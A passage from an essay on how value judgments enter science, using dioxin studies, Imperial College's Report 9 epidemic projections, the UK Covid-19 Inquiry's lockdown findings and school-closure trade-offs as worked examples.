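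A pathologist who calls every borderline slide cancerous will miss few tumours but may make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, so that industry pays for unnecessary regulation. If she calls every borderline slide healthy, regulators may miss a real danger to the public. Researchers usually hide which animals received which dose, so that a lenient or strict pathologist treats every group alike. This couldn't fully work here because most of the borderline slides came from the two higher-dose groups, which a pathologist could recognise by the visible liver damage the doses had caused.

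The results were also hard to interpret. Rats on the lowest dose had about as much cancer as the control group, which might mean that the dose was safe or that the study was too small to detect the harm. With only 50 female rats in each group, a dose that gave cancer to an extra 1% of animals would cause half a case on average. In a million people, the same increase would be 10,000 cases. However, eight of the nine cancerous livers in the middle group also showed signs of poisoning. The cancers might therefore have been a by-product of the poisoning, which toxicologists generally expect to stop below some dose. Both interpretations were plausible, and countries that assumed a safe dose went on to permit about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those, like the United States, that did not. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but even one with 200 rats cost about $3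 million.

A regulator who receives only a final probability can't see these choices, so she may adjust for a worry that others have already adjusted for. Suppose the pathologist calls borderline slides cancerous to be on the safe side, the statistician picks a lenient significance level for the same reason, and the regulator then sets her own threshold at 0.1 because missing a danger would be much worse than a false alarm. The rule could end up much stricter than any of the three thought justified. This is a problem for Douglas's view as well as Jeffrey's, and the three can avoid it only if each knows what the others did.

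Douglas doesn't think scientists could hand their value judgments to somebody else and deal only with the data. An overseer would have to follow the research through every choice and have the power to change it, and often only the researchers know what might go wrong. Rudner had wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists were, before testing the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Douglas describes how several of them realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and how Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was infinitesimal. Few people outside Los Alamos could have thought of the danger, and fewer could have ruled it out.

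### What values may and may not do

Douglas argues that values can play a part in assessing evidence without letting scientists report whatever suits their politics. She distinguishes between a direct and an indirect role for values. In a direct role, a value is itself the reason for a choice, as when a researcher refuses to experiment on people without their consent. She accepts a direct role when scientists choose projects, set ethical limits on their methods or decide how to use a technology. She argues that when they assess evidence, they may not treat wanting a claim to be true as evidence for it, and may use values only indirectly, to decide how much evidence to demand.

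In the formula, values belong in the costs and must stay out of p. A pathologist may call a borderline slide cancerous because she thinks missing a carcinogen is the worse error, but she must not let a dislike of Dow Chemical lead her to see a tumour. The indirect role of values also shrinks as the evidence improves. Once p reaches 0.999, both toxicologists will tell the public that the chemical is dangerous.

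Honest scientists can follow the distinction as a rule, but it is less useful to a suspicious outsider. A cautious pathologist and a dishonest one could report the same number of tumours. To tell them apart, someone else has to be able to examine the slides and know what rule the pathologist applied to the doubtful ones.

Some critics think the value-free ideal makes suspicion worse. In *A Veneer of Objectivity*, a philosopher at the University of California, Merced, argues that industries have exploited it. If science is supposed to contain no values, an opponent can discredit inconvenient climate or pollution research by calling it politically motivated. But people can abuse a good ideal too, so this abuse doesn't show that the ideal is wrong.

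### Betz's defence of the value-free ideal

Stamenkovic (2024) describes a "value-laden turn" in the philosophy of science, a clear move towards giving values more influence over research. Some philosophers have resisted it. Jacob Stegenga, in *Bias in science can and must be exposed*, argues that scientists should always strive to keep values out of their research and can use the scientific method to gradually remove their prejudices. Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) argues that if experts' values shape their findings, and those findings shape policy, a handful of experts will set goals that democratic institutions should set.

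Betz accepts much of the case against the ideal, but rejects the assumption that useful advice has to consist of unhedged statements such as "dioxin is safe below this dose". Scientists can hedge by giving a range instead of a single number, running several models instead of choosing one, or showing how the answer changes with the significance level. They can also say that something is possible without saying that it is likely, or put a disputed assumption after an "if". Unlike Jeffrey, Betz doesn't need them to produce a probability. On this view, the seven pathologists needn't have voted, because they could have reported the lowest and highest defensible counts.

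Douglas's objection about uncertain uncertainties applies here too, because somebody has to decide that the range is wide enough. Betz answers that scientists can weaken a claim until no reasonable person would doubt it, but the weaker the claim, the less it helps anyone choose. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, maintain that research involves unavoidable trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and the school district example illustrates one of them. An epidemiologist could be almost certain that closing the schools would avert between 0 and 10,000 deaths, but that range would be useless to the board. She could instead publish a bolder range of 4 to 7 deaths or a safer one of 2 to 10. A board member who values an averted death at 10,000 pupil-weeks will vote to close the schools only if the number is above 8. He would vote to keep them open if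 she published the bolder range but would be undecided if she published the safer one, so her choice of range influences his vote.

She could publish both ranges and state how likely each is to be wrong, which would return most of the choice to the board. Betz's method works well here, but less well when a study involves dozens of choices, as an epidemic model does, because nobody could publish or read the results for every combination.

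### What counts as a COVID-19 death

Values can also enter through the words scientists use. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. Strassman (2023) reports in *Science in the Real* that Zeynep Pamuk gives "harm" and "damage" as examples. Even "COVID-19 death", which seems purely descriptive, requires a judgment, because people can die with several conditions and somebody has to decide which deaths to count.

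In a hypothetical town, 60 people died within 28 days of a positive test during one wave of the virus. The virus killed 45 of them and worsened another fatal illness in 10. The other 5 died of unrelated causes, such as road accidents. The virus also killed 20 people who had never had a test or who died more than 28 days after one.

| Which deaths the town counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Everyone who died within 28 days of a positive test | 60 |
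| Everyone whose death was mainly due to the virus | 65 |
| Everyone whose death the virus caused or hastened | 75 |

All three totals are correct, and officials who publish different ones don't disagree about any patient. They choose a total to suit its purpose. The 28-day rule is quick to apply and needs no medical opinion, so it suits a daily bulletin. It is a poor guide to how many people the virus killed, since it includes the road accidents and misses 20 people. Choosing between 65 and 75 is harder, because it depends on whether a death that the virus brought forward by a few weeks belongs in the same total as one it brought forward by thirty years. If the town council uses the total to decide how much schooling to give up, it has already made part of that decision by choosing a rule.

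The table also depends on doctors knowing what killed each patient, but a doctor may have to fill in a death certificate for someone who was frail, feverish and never tested. Like the pathologist, she risks exaggerating the danger if she names the virus too readily and concealing it if she names it too rarely. Douglas notes that death certificates are sometimes wrong, and that for some rare cancers nobody knows how often, so researchers who use them can't reasonably be expected to carry a precise margin of error through their calculations.

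Once the town has chosen a rule, the number of deaths that fit it is a matter of fact, not opinion, and an official who reports 30 is wrong under all three rules. But if someone announces a number of COVID-19 deaths without stating the rule, a critic who applies another rule will get a different total and may conclude that the first was a lie.

### Whose values should scientists use?

If scientists can't avoid every value judgment, they could use their own values and disclose them. Readers could then see which values went into a result, and Douglas expects that scientists who state their values will find it easier to work out why they disagree. But a parent who learns that an epidemiologist treats missed dangers as nine times worse than false alarms may have a reason to distrust the result and still can't tell what it would have been with a ratio of two. Researchers have also run experiments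 to test whether disclosure makes people trust scientists more.

Alternatively, people could rely on scientists who share their values. Andrew Schroeder rejects both ideas in *Democratic Values*. Matching scientists to citizens would work badly in a pandemic, when a whole country has to live under the same rules, and it might leave each political party with its own epidemiologists. Schroeder proposes that when scientists have to appeal to values, they should use the public's values, which he calls democratic values, rather than their own. An epidemiologist would then choose her assumptions much as a civil servant carries out a policy she might not have voted for.

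This answers Betz's worry about experts setting society's goals, provided that someone can find out what the public values. The Dutch survey about ways out of lockdown shows how hard that can be. Its three groups of respondents valued an averted death so differently that a scientist who used the average would represent none of them. Pamuk has suggested a "science court", in which randomly chosen citizens would hear experts and weigh the values involved. Strassman reports that Pamuk recognises this would be almost impossible to arrange in a crisis.

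The public may also hold values that a scientist finds abhorrent, for instance that the deaths of some minority matter less. Schroeder takes up this problem in *The Limits of Democratizing Science: When Scientists Should Ignore the Public* and, as its subtitle indicates, does not think the public's values should always prevail. But a scientist who overrules the public is again using her own values in those cases, so she should say when she does it.

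Disclosing value judgments and relying on the public's values work better together than as alternatives. Where a value judgment could change the result, scientists can report the result under several values without deciding whose are right. They need the public's values mainly when there are too many choices to vary or when they must give a single figure, such as the total in a daily bulletin. Even then, they can state which values they used so that others can substitute their own.

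### The separation that survives

Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgments in their work, because they make these judgments haphazardly when they refuse to notice them. The two sides have since moved closer together than their slogans suggest. Betz points out that Douglas herself recommends stating results conditionally, with the value assumptions spelled out. He considers such a result value-free because the scientist no longer asserts the assumptions, while Douglas would add that scientists made other value judgments in reaching it. On either view, scientists can usefully separate facts from recommendations without making science free of values, as long as they state the value assumptions their results rest on. People with other values can then change those assumptions and see how the results change.

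In all three counts of the dioxin slides, rats on the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than the control group. A regulator can rely on that finding whether the pathologists were strict or lenient about borderline slides. But accepting the claim that the lowest dose is safe depends on how much it matters to miss an increase in cancer too small to detect in 50 rats. If she hears both claims described as "the science", she cannot tell that the second depends on a value judgment she might not share.

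## How epidemic projections were treated as instructions

An epidemic model has to account for what millions of people will do over the coming months, including how they will respond to rules that no government has made yet. Modellers therefore usually publish projections rather than forecasts. A projection estimates what would happen if stated assumptions held, while a forecast predicts what will happen. "If nobody changes their behaviour, half a million people will die" is a projection, and it can be correct even if far fewer people die, because people may change their behaviour.

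The pandemic's best-known projections came from Imperial College London on 16 March 2020. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually known as Report 9, presented simulations of the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States. That day the British government introduced advisory restrictions, including household quarantine and social distancing, and a week later it imposed a mandatory lockdown. The researchers had not modelled a complete lockdown, and they had left out much of what a government has to weigh before imposing one, but the sequence of events made it easy to conclude that the science had required it.

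### What went into Report 9

The team adapted a model built for planning against pandemic influenza. It uses census and other data to place simulated people in households, schools and workplaces. They can infect one another there and in the wider community.

The result depends heavily on a few inputs. One is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. The team set it at 2.4, based on the epidemic's early growth in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, from 0.002% of children under 10 to 9.3% of people over 80. They expected 4.4% of infected people to need hospital treatment, and 30% of those to need critical care. Britain had room for about 5,000 critical care patients, even with emergency beds.

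These numbers roughly reproduce the headline figure. With an R0 of 2.4 and no precautions, 81% of the population becomes infected in the model. In a country of about 65 million people, that is about 53 million infections. If 0.9% of those infected die, there are about 470,000 deaths. The full simulation gave 510,000.

That figure was very uncertain. The team's range for the fatality rate ran from 0.4% to 1.4%, which by itself would put the total between about 230,000 and 790,000. Their comparisons of policies were more reliable, because the relative effectiveness of the measures hardly changed when they varied R0 and the fatality rate.

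### Mitigation, suppression and the word "viable"

Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic but lets it continue, so people gradually become immune by catching the virus. Suppression reduces the number of people each case infects to below one, so the epidemic shrinks. The table shows their results for Great Britain with an R0 of 2.4. In the two suppression rows, social distancing begins when hospitals diagnose 100 new critical care cases in a week, stops when cases fall far enough, and restarts if they rise again.

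| Policy | Projected deaths | Peak demand for critical care | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | More than 30 times capacity | None |
| Best mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, distance the over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity | 3 months (4 for the over-70s) |
| Suppression: isolate cases, quarantine their households, distance everyone | 87,000 | About twice capacity | Distancing for 83% of two years |
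| The same suppression measures, plus closing schools and universities | 13,000 | About a third of capacity | Distancing for 77% of two years |

Stricter measures did not always save more lives in the model. Adding school and university closures to the best mitigation package lowered the peak in demand for beds further, but reduced the share of deaths prevented from 49% to about 30%. Stricter measures leave fewer people immune when the restrictions end after three months, so the model produces a larger second wave. Closing schools helped much more as part of suppression, though the modellers assumed that children spread the virus as much as adults do.

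Imperial College London's Report 9, published in March 2020, stated that it did not consider the ethical or economic implications of either mitigating or suppressing the COVID-19 epidemic. It acknowledged that suppression carried "enormous social and economic costs", which might themselves damage health. It also warned that nobody had ever tried such disruptive public health measures for so long, and that suppression might not succeed in the long run.

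Imperial College London's Report 9 concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", and that countries such as the UK would need to adopt it imminently. Like "safe", the word "viable" implies a value judgement, in this case that a country should not accept the outcome projected under mitigation, which was 250,000 deaths and eight times as many critical care patients as beds. Most people would probably have agreed. The death toll would also have been higher than 250,000, because that figure assumed that hospitals could treat every patient.

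Still, the harms left out of Report 9 could matter a great deal. If 65 million people keep their distance 77% of the time for two years, that adds up to about 100 million person-years of distancing. Compared with the best mitigation package, the strictest suppression package averts about 237,000 deaths, or one for every 420 person-years. If a year of distancing is as bad as losing 1% of a year of life, the distancing needed to avert one death is as bad as losing about four years of life. If it is as bad as losing 5%, the figure is about 21 years. Someone who thinks averting a typical death saves ten years of life would choose suppression in the first case and might choose mitigation in the second. This calculation is crude, since it ignores lost schooling and income, the burdens of mitigation and the patients whom full hospitals would turn away. But the choice still depends on how bad a year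 of distancing is, and Report 9 contains no figure for that.

### How "if" became "must"

Ferguson and colleagues had already turned a projection into a recommendation, and journalists repeated it. On 17 March the online mathematics magazine Plus told readers that, according to the study, "we need to" suppress the epidemic. New Atlas, a technology site, called the results "recommendations". Neither was careless, given what the modellers had written. A summary from Johns Hopkins was more careful. It said that suppression might be the only way to avoid exceeding hospital capacity, which lets readers ask what they would give up to avoid that outcome.

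Lockdown was a further choice beyond suppression. The strictest package in Report 9 cut contacts at work by only 25%. Report 9 described this package as stopping short of a complete lockdown, which would also have prevented people from going to work. A government could have accepted every number in the paper and tried that package first. There were practical reasons for doing more, since the model assumed that only half of households would comply with quarantine and nobody knew how many would. But compelling people to stay at home, rather than advising them to keep their distance, raises questions about liberty and punishment that the model did not address.

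SAGE considered *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* on 16 March alongside three other papers, and the government published it on 12 June. In its online note, the government warned that the results "should not be interpreted as a forecast" and called them illustrative outputs under a set of assumptions. The warning was correct, but by then the country had been in lockdown for most of the spring.

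New facts did contribute to the change of policy. The BBC reported that, until mid-March, the plan had been to use measures short of lockdown to produce a manageable wave of infections over the summer. Patrick Vallance later said that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the epidemic so precisely. BuzzFeed reported that Azra Ghani, who co-wrote Report 9, told journalists at a briefing that the team had expected herd immunity to build, but now realised that "it's not possible to cope with that".

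The paper gives two reasons for the change. The team had doubled its estimate of how many people would need critical care, based on experience in Italy and Britain, and the National Health Service had become surer of how many it could treat. But the new estimate cannot be the whole explanation, because even under the old one, demand would have been about four times capacity with the best mitigation package.

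### Who chooses the scenarios

A policy that nobody has modelled can easily drop out of the discussion. In the school district example, closing for 8 weeks averted 4 deaths, but pupils lost 80,000 pupil-weeks of schooling. Suppose that closing for 3 weeks would avert 3 deaths with a loss of 30,000 pupil-weeks, but the epidemiologist was asked only about 8 weeks. A board member who values an averted death at 22,000 pupil-weeks will vote for the 8-week closure, because the benefit of 88,000 is greater than the loss of 80,000. Although every number she received was correct, she would have much preferred the 3-week closure, with a benefit of 66,000 and a loss of 30,000.

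In early March 2020 the neglected policy was lockdown, which John Edmunds had not been sure politicians would accept. Pym's BBC report on the Inquiry's findings, *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, also describes caution about lockdown among SAGE's experts. This can become circular, because modellers leave out a policy they think ministers will reject, and ministers have little reason to consider a policy when nobody has shown them what it would do. It is for ministers to decide whether the public should tolerate a lockdown, but they could not consider this properly until somebody had estimated the consequences.

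Report 9 only partly corrected that omission. It had no scenario in which people cut their contacts without government orders, although the modellers expected them to. It also did not model widespread testing and contact tracing as an alternative, though it suggested that South Korea's methods might become more feasible once cases had fallen. These omissions are understandable in a paper written in a hurry about a new virus. But when Report 9 called suppression the only viable strategy, it could only be comparing suppression with the other strategies it had considered.

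When officials commission modelling, their choice of scenarios can also mislead the public. Suppose they ask modellers to project a new variant's effects only under assumptions bad enough to require restrictions, because a mild variant would require no decision. That may be a sensible use of the modellers' time, but if the government publishes the results without explaining how it chose the scenarios, the public may mistake the worst plausible cases for the full range of what might happen. The modellers should say who chose the scenarios and what those scenarios leave out.

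Modellers also need to know what ministers are trying to achieve. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, SAGE's advice was less effective because the government did not state its objectives clearly. If ministers don't say whether they want to protect hospitals, minimise deaths or keep schools open, modellers have to choose which result to put first.

### Were the models good enough?

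*How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis* (Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg, 2020) argues that governments imposed lockdowns on inadequate evidence. The three writers start from the liberal principle that a state needs strong evidence before it restricts basic liberties, just as it needs strong evidence of guilt before it imprisons someone. They argue that the data and models available in spring 2020, including Report 9, fell short of this standard. In the paper's abstract, they accept that lockdowns can be justified in theory and decline to argue that milder policies were better.

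Van Basshuysen and White (2021), in *Were Lockdowns Justified?*, replied mainly on the facts, and their replies are convincing. Their critics had complained about early World Health Organization fatality rates of up to 3.4%, which were too high because officials were mostly recording severe cases. Ferguson and colleagues had instead used a rate of 0.9%, which van Basshuysen and White say was well within the range that researchers accepted a year later. The critics had also cited a model that predicted more than 15,000 deaths in Sweden by the end of April, far above the actual number. That was a different model from Report 9's, though it borrowed some of the report's assumptions.

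Van Basshuysen and White's defence of the bed projections, which Winsberg and his co-authors had called too pessimistic, is weaker. They looked for the scenario closest to what Britain did, which had an R0 of 2.4 and distancing that began at 300 new critical care cases a week. The projected peak was 4,000 occupied critical care beds, and the real peak in April was roughly 3,900 in England alone. They call the projection "remarkably accurate".

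But the match depends on which scenario they picked. Report 9's projected peaks for the strictest package range from 920 to 5,600 beds. The real restrictions were also tighter than those in the model, and the projection covered Scotland and Wales as well as England, so an accurate model should have projected somewhat more than the English figure. The model was therefore too optimistic, at least for this scenario, and its projection of deaths was much further off. It projected 34,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years, while the Inquiry's later estimate implies about 48,000 in England by 1 July 2020.

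Winsberg and his co-authors also suspected epidemiologists of leaning towards alarm, because modellers suffer more for underestimating an epidemic than for overestimating it. Van Basshuysen and White answer that the evidence from Report 9, if anything, suggests the opposite. Yet Ferguson and colleagues described their assumptions about each measure as "largely conservative (i.e. pessimistic)". Pessimistic assumptions can be a reasonable way to handle inductive risk, but they make each measure look less effective and so strengthen the case for combining several.

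Even once the facts are corrected, people can disagree about how much evidence a government needs. Van Basshuysen and White suggest that the normal standard may not apply in an emergency, when waiting for strong evidence can mean acting too late. Their opponents compare lockdown to imprisonment, which makes a wrongful lockdown the error to avoid. That priority is easier to accept for prison, because harm does not usually double every few days while a verdict is delayed. But an emergency justifies acting on weak evidence only while better evidence is unavailable, and a government that extends a lockdown for months has time to collect it.

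In a later exchange, Winsberg and his co-authors stressed that saying leaders had failed to meet their burden of proof was different from saying lockdowns were unjustified. The distinction matters because a government can reach the right decision on poor evidence, and its citizens may still have reason to complain about how it decided. Van Basshuysen and White thought Winsberg's group had misunderstood their reply, which did not claim that lockdowns were justified.

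### Why the projections are hard to score

An epidemic projection can change the behaviour it is based on, whereas predicting an eclipse has no effect on the moon. If a modeller projects half a million deaths on the assumption that behaviour stays the same, the projection may frighten people into staying at home or persuade a government to close the pubs. Either response makes the assumption false, so nobody will observe the outcome the projection described.

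This leads people to judge the figure of 510,000 deaths in opposite ways. *The fantasy prediction of 510,000 deaths* (The Spectator Australia, June 2021) treated it as a discredited prediction. But a low death toll after months of restrictions cannot discredit a claim about what would have happened without them. Defenders of lockdown, in turn, can't subtract the actual deaths from 510,000 and count the difference as lives saved by the policy. Some people would have stayed at home whatever the government did, and Ferguson and colleagues themselves called a complete absence of precautions unlikely.

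Precautions like these can undermine a policy as well as a projection. In a 2023 statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a witness recalls receiving a draft paper on 7 March 2020. It argued that mitigation would fail if people responded to full hospitals by seeing less of one another. The strategy relied on enough people catching the virus to build up immunity. If frightened people avoided infection, the epidemic would slow before that happened, and the country would still be vulnerable after its hospitals had filled. One scenario in the draft, with no mitigation, projected 531,000 deaths, close to the figure published in Report 9 nine days later.

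Parts of a projection can still be tested. Researchers can compare the inputs with later evidence, as van Basshuysen and White did with the fatality rate. In another statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), a witness defending Report 9 put the doubling time of infections in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days, within the range the paper had explored. Anyone can also reproduce the published tables with the files in Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon's *CovidSim Report 9*. This confirms that the program produces those numbers from those assumptions. It doesn't show that the assumptions were right. The most informative test would be to run the original model with the restrictions and behaviour that occurred, but researchers would first have to work out how much people changed their behaviour, and why.

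### The Inquiry's verdict on the first lockdown

In November 2025 the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* rejected the criticism that the four UK governments had been wrong to impose a lockdown on 23 March 2020. They had received "clear and compelling advice" to do so. In her statement on publishing the report, Hallett said that no government acting on its "overarching duty to preserve life" could ignore that advice or tolerate so many deaths. She added that the governments had no choice by then, but only because they had failed to act sooner.

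Hallett criticised ministers for saying that they were following the science, and her own phrase "no choice" is similar. But she states the premise that connects the evidence to the policy, a duty to preserve life, so readers can examine it. That duty does not settle the matter as easily as she suggests. She says in the same statement that lockdowns delayed the diagnosis and treatment of other illnesses, so the government also had to count the deaths a lockdown might cause. The virus threatened to kill hundreds of thousands of people, so the balance in March 2020 probably still favoured drastic action. It is less certain that a mandatory lockdown was needed, and Hallett herself thinks that earlier restrictions might have made one unnecessary.

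She also said that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000. When infections double every four days, they multiply by about 3.4 in a week. If growth had continued at that rate until 23 March and the lockdown had worked equally well on either date, starting a week earlier would have prevented about 70% of the deaths. The lower estimate of 48% would make sense if the advisory measures of 16 March had already slowed the spread.

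The figure is another model result that some readers took for an observation. Hallett used the phrase "the evidence suggests" for it in her statement, but the Inquiry's short summary says that "modelling shows" there would have been 23,000 fewer deaths. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reported their criticism and noted that the estimate came from Ferguson's team at Imperial.

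The UK's statistics regulator also objected. In February 2026 its head, Ed Humpherson, warned the Inquiry in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the report's executive summary risked misleading readers about what the 23,000 referred to, because the counterfactual (the imagined scenario that the model compares with real events) was unclear. Connah replied for the Inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the regulator was concerned about excessive certainty and was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions on the timing of lockdowns. The distinction is fair, because an earlier lockdown could have saved many lives even if nobody can say whether the number was 10,000 or 30,000.

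Even if accurate, the estimate would cover only deaths from COVID-19 in England up to 1 July. Some of the people spared by then might have died in the autumn, and Ferguson and colleagues had warned that more successful suppression could lead to a larger epidemic later if no vaccine was available. The estimate also leaves out the effects of lockdown on other patients, children and incomes. Starmer (2025), summarising the report for Parliament as prime minister, said the government's advice had lacked proper economic and social modelling. UnHerd (2025) published a fierce attack on the Inquiry for ignoring research on deaths from all causes, including those caused by lockdowns.

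Counting other harms could weaken or strengthen the case for an earlier lockdown. If locking down a week earlier had meant a week more of lockdown, the extra week's harms would have to be weighed against the 23,000 lives. But with fewer infections to bring down, the lockdown might have been shorter, and the children and patients who suffered from it might have been better off too. Which is more likely depends on how long a lockdown that began on 16 March would have lasted. That is hard to estimate because it depends on when ministers would have chosen to end it, and the Inquiry found that none of the four governments had a strategy for doing so.

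## School closures as a trade-off presented as necessity

Two days after Imperial College published Report 9, the British government decided to close schools to most children. Schools in England still admitted vulnerable children and the children of critical workers, according to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. That exception was already a trade-off, because a nurse with a six-year-old at home can't easily work on a ward. According to another statement to the inquiry, some year groups returned on 1 June 2020 and everyone else in the autumn, then schools closed again in January 2021 and fully reopened in March.

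Very few of the children sent home were in danger from the virus, as SAGE said in November 2020. Hallett therefore describes closing schools as a way to protect adults. Asking this of children can be fair, since they also suffer if their grandparents die or the hospitals fill up. But that is a judgment about fairness between generations, and ministers could make it properly only if they knew roughly what children would have to give up.

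### What ministers knew in March 2020

The benefits were uncertain too. The education magazine Tes reported in *Covid inquiry* (2024) that Scottish ministers had been advised that the available evidence did not suggest closures would slow transmission "to a great extent". John Swinney, then Scotland's education secretary, announced on 19 March that schools would close the next day. Report 9 was more favourable to closures, but partly because of its assumptions about how infectious children were.

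The decision was also hurried. A campaign group's briefing, the Children's Rights Alliance for England's *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, notes that the Inquiry contrasted it with the longer deliberation over whether to lock down London. Yet SAGE had been advising since 4 February that mass school closures were possible. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Susan Acland-Hood, answering for the Department for Education, agreed that the department accepted this advice had not prompted any operational planning. The Inquiry also heard that a single day of planning went into the closures, though BBC News' *One day of planning went into Covid school closures, inquiry hears* reports that Boris Johnson rejects that description. The Welsh government has admitted "inadequate planning", and the Scottish government "limited preparedness".

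Even so, the first closure has a good defence. Nobody had a vaccine, and hospitals were filling. The virus was spreading so fast that waiting a week to find out more would have more than tripled infections, while pupils kept at home for that week would have missed a week of school. Closing too late was a much worse error than closing unnecessarily, so it made sense to close schools first and study the consequences afterwards.

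Once schools close, somebody has to study the effects, and the argument that closures are necessary gets weaker with every month they continue. Save the Children, in *Children's Rights in Covid Decision Making*, accepts that closures may have been necessary for a time in March 2020 but argues that the harm to children's wellbeing in later months was avoidable. People who disagree about whether closures were right are often talking about different months.

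### What closing schools does to an epidemic

The effect of a school closure depends on what everyone else is doing. Suppose that closing schools always cuts R, the number of people each case infects, by 15% (an invented figure). The table shows how much the result still varies.

| R with schools open | R with schools closed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.04 | The epidemic still grows fast |
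| 1.1 | 0.94 | The epidemic starts to shrink instead of growing |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | An epidemic that was already shrinking shrinks faster |

The middle row is the only one in which closing schools decides whether the epidemic grows. Even there, closing them isn't strictly necessary, because any other measure that cut R by a little over 9% would also bring it below 1. A government might achieve that by closing pubs or keeping more people out of offices. When a minister in that position says that schools have to close, he means that he prefers closing them to the alternatives. He may have good reasons, but some of them must come from outside epidemiology.

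The effect of closing schools is hard to measure because Britain and many other countries introduced several measures within a week or two. In Britain, schools closed four days after the advisory restrictions began and three days before lockdown. Infections take days to produce symptoms and longer to produce hospital admissions, so nobody could tell from the April figures which of the three had caused the decline. Researchers can fit the same data whether they attribute most of the decline to school closures or to lockdown.

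Closing schools can also reduce infections by keeping parents at home with young children, so that they meet fewer people at work. Infections can therefore fall because of a closure even if children passed on very little of the virus. A government that wanted this benefit could have told the parents to work from home and left the children in class. Estimates from March 2020 are also of little use for judging the effects of reopening a year later with masks, tests and a different variant.

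Comparing places that closed schools at different times helps, but people in places that close early may already be frightened and staying at home. Given these problems, modelling studies unsurprisingly disagreed about whether closures reduced transmission at all. Their disagreement is consistent with a moderate effect that mattered a great deal in some months and hardly at all in others.

Other European governments looked at the same uncertain evidence in April 2020 and decided that young children should be in class. Sweden moved teaching for its older teenagers online that spring but kept schools open for younger children. Denmark closed its schools in March and began bringing the youngest pupils back in mid-April, about six weeks before England did the same for a few year groups. Neither country proves that England was wrong. Denmark reopened after an early lockdown, when it had relatively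 few infections, which puts it near the bottom row of the table. Sweden had many more deaths that spring than its Nordic neighbours, though it also differed from them in many other ways.

### What children lost

How much learning a pupil loses when a school closes depends on their home. In a hypothetical school of 100 pupils that closes for ten weeks, eighty have a computer and a quiet room, and learn half as much as they would in class. The other twenty have neither and learn nothing. The first group loses the equivalent of 400 pupil-weeks and the second loses 200, so a fifth of the pupils bear a third of the loss. An official who knew only the total of 600 pupil-weeks, or who assumed that every family had a laptop, would miss this disparity.

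According to the Children's Rights Alliance for England, the Inquiry found that policy discussions did not always consider families who couldn't afford laptops, or parents who had to work from home while looking after children in a confined space. It blamed this on a lack of diversity among decision-makers. It also called the government's delay in extending free school meals to the holidays a "blunder". Ministers didn't need epidemiology to understand these problems, and could have learned about most of them from head teachers.

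In many countries, pupils came out of the pandemic behind earlier year groups at the same age, and pupils from poorer families had usually fallen further behind. That gap reflects the whole pandemic, including illness, bereavement and lost income, so researchers have to isolate the effect of closures by comparing similar pupils whose schools closed for different lengths of time. Test scores also leave out the youngest children. David Taylor-Robinson, the Inquiry's expert witness on child health inequalities, stressed how much children's early development depends on play and on seeing family and friends, and Hallett adds that early skills may be difficult to recover once the chance to learn them has gone.

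Schools also protect children, because teachers notice bruises, hunger and absences. Hallett calls schools a vital part of the child protection system and says that closing them put children at greater risk by making them less visible. She cites a 31% rise in incidents of death or serious harm to children under one in England between April and September 2020, compared with the same months of 2019. Babies don't go to school, so this is evidence about lockdown and the loss of other contacts, but it is little evidence about the effect of closing schools. For school-age children, the statistics could understate abuse. If teachers make many of the reports and no longer see the children, reports can fall while abuse rises.

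One in five adults reported symptoms of depression between June 2020 and early 2021, double the proportion before the pandemic. Some were parents teaching their children at home while working, but the figure doesn't show how many, or how they would have fared if schools had stayed open while the virus spread.

These harms were foreseeable even if their size was not. Johnson told the Inquiry that a rise in child abuse and violence was not an obvious risk and that he had learned of it from the first lockdown. Martin Hewitt, who chaired the National Police Chiefs' Council, called the risks "self-evident" and pointed to early reports of rising domestic abuse in China and Italy. Hallett agreed with Hewitt, and she is surely right. Anyone who knew that some homes were dangerous could have worked out, without data from a lockdown, that children would be spending more time in them.

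Children's organisations go further, arguing in a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Cabinet minutes rarely mention children's rights and interests, and that ministers saw children mainly as potential carriers of disease. They say that an official, Indra Morris, asked a Cabinet meeting "What about children?" and was told that the meeting was focusing on a health pandemic. The organisations are a party to the Inquiry and are advocating a position, but Michael Gove, a senior minister at the time, also conceded that the government "did not pay enough attention" to the impact on children. Meanwhile, the Children's Commissioner's Office in England was asking whether the measures affecting children were proportionate, according to a statement to the Inquiry.

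### Six feet or three

In the United States, whether schools could open depended largely on how far apart pupils had to be. The CDC advised people to stay six feet apart, and many school districts applied this to classrooms. In March 2021 the CDC reduced the recommended distance between pupils to three feet in most classrooms, provided everyone wore masks.

A hypothetical class of 28 pupils shows why this mattered. Its classroom fits a grid of desks measuring 18 by 24 feet between the centres of the outermost desks.

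| Distance between desks | Grid | Pupils who fit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 feet | 4 by 5 | 20 |
| 4.5 feet | 5 by 6 | 30 |
| 3 feet | 7 by 9 | 63 |

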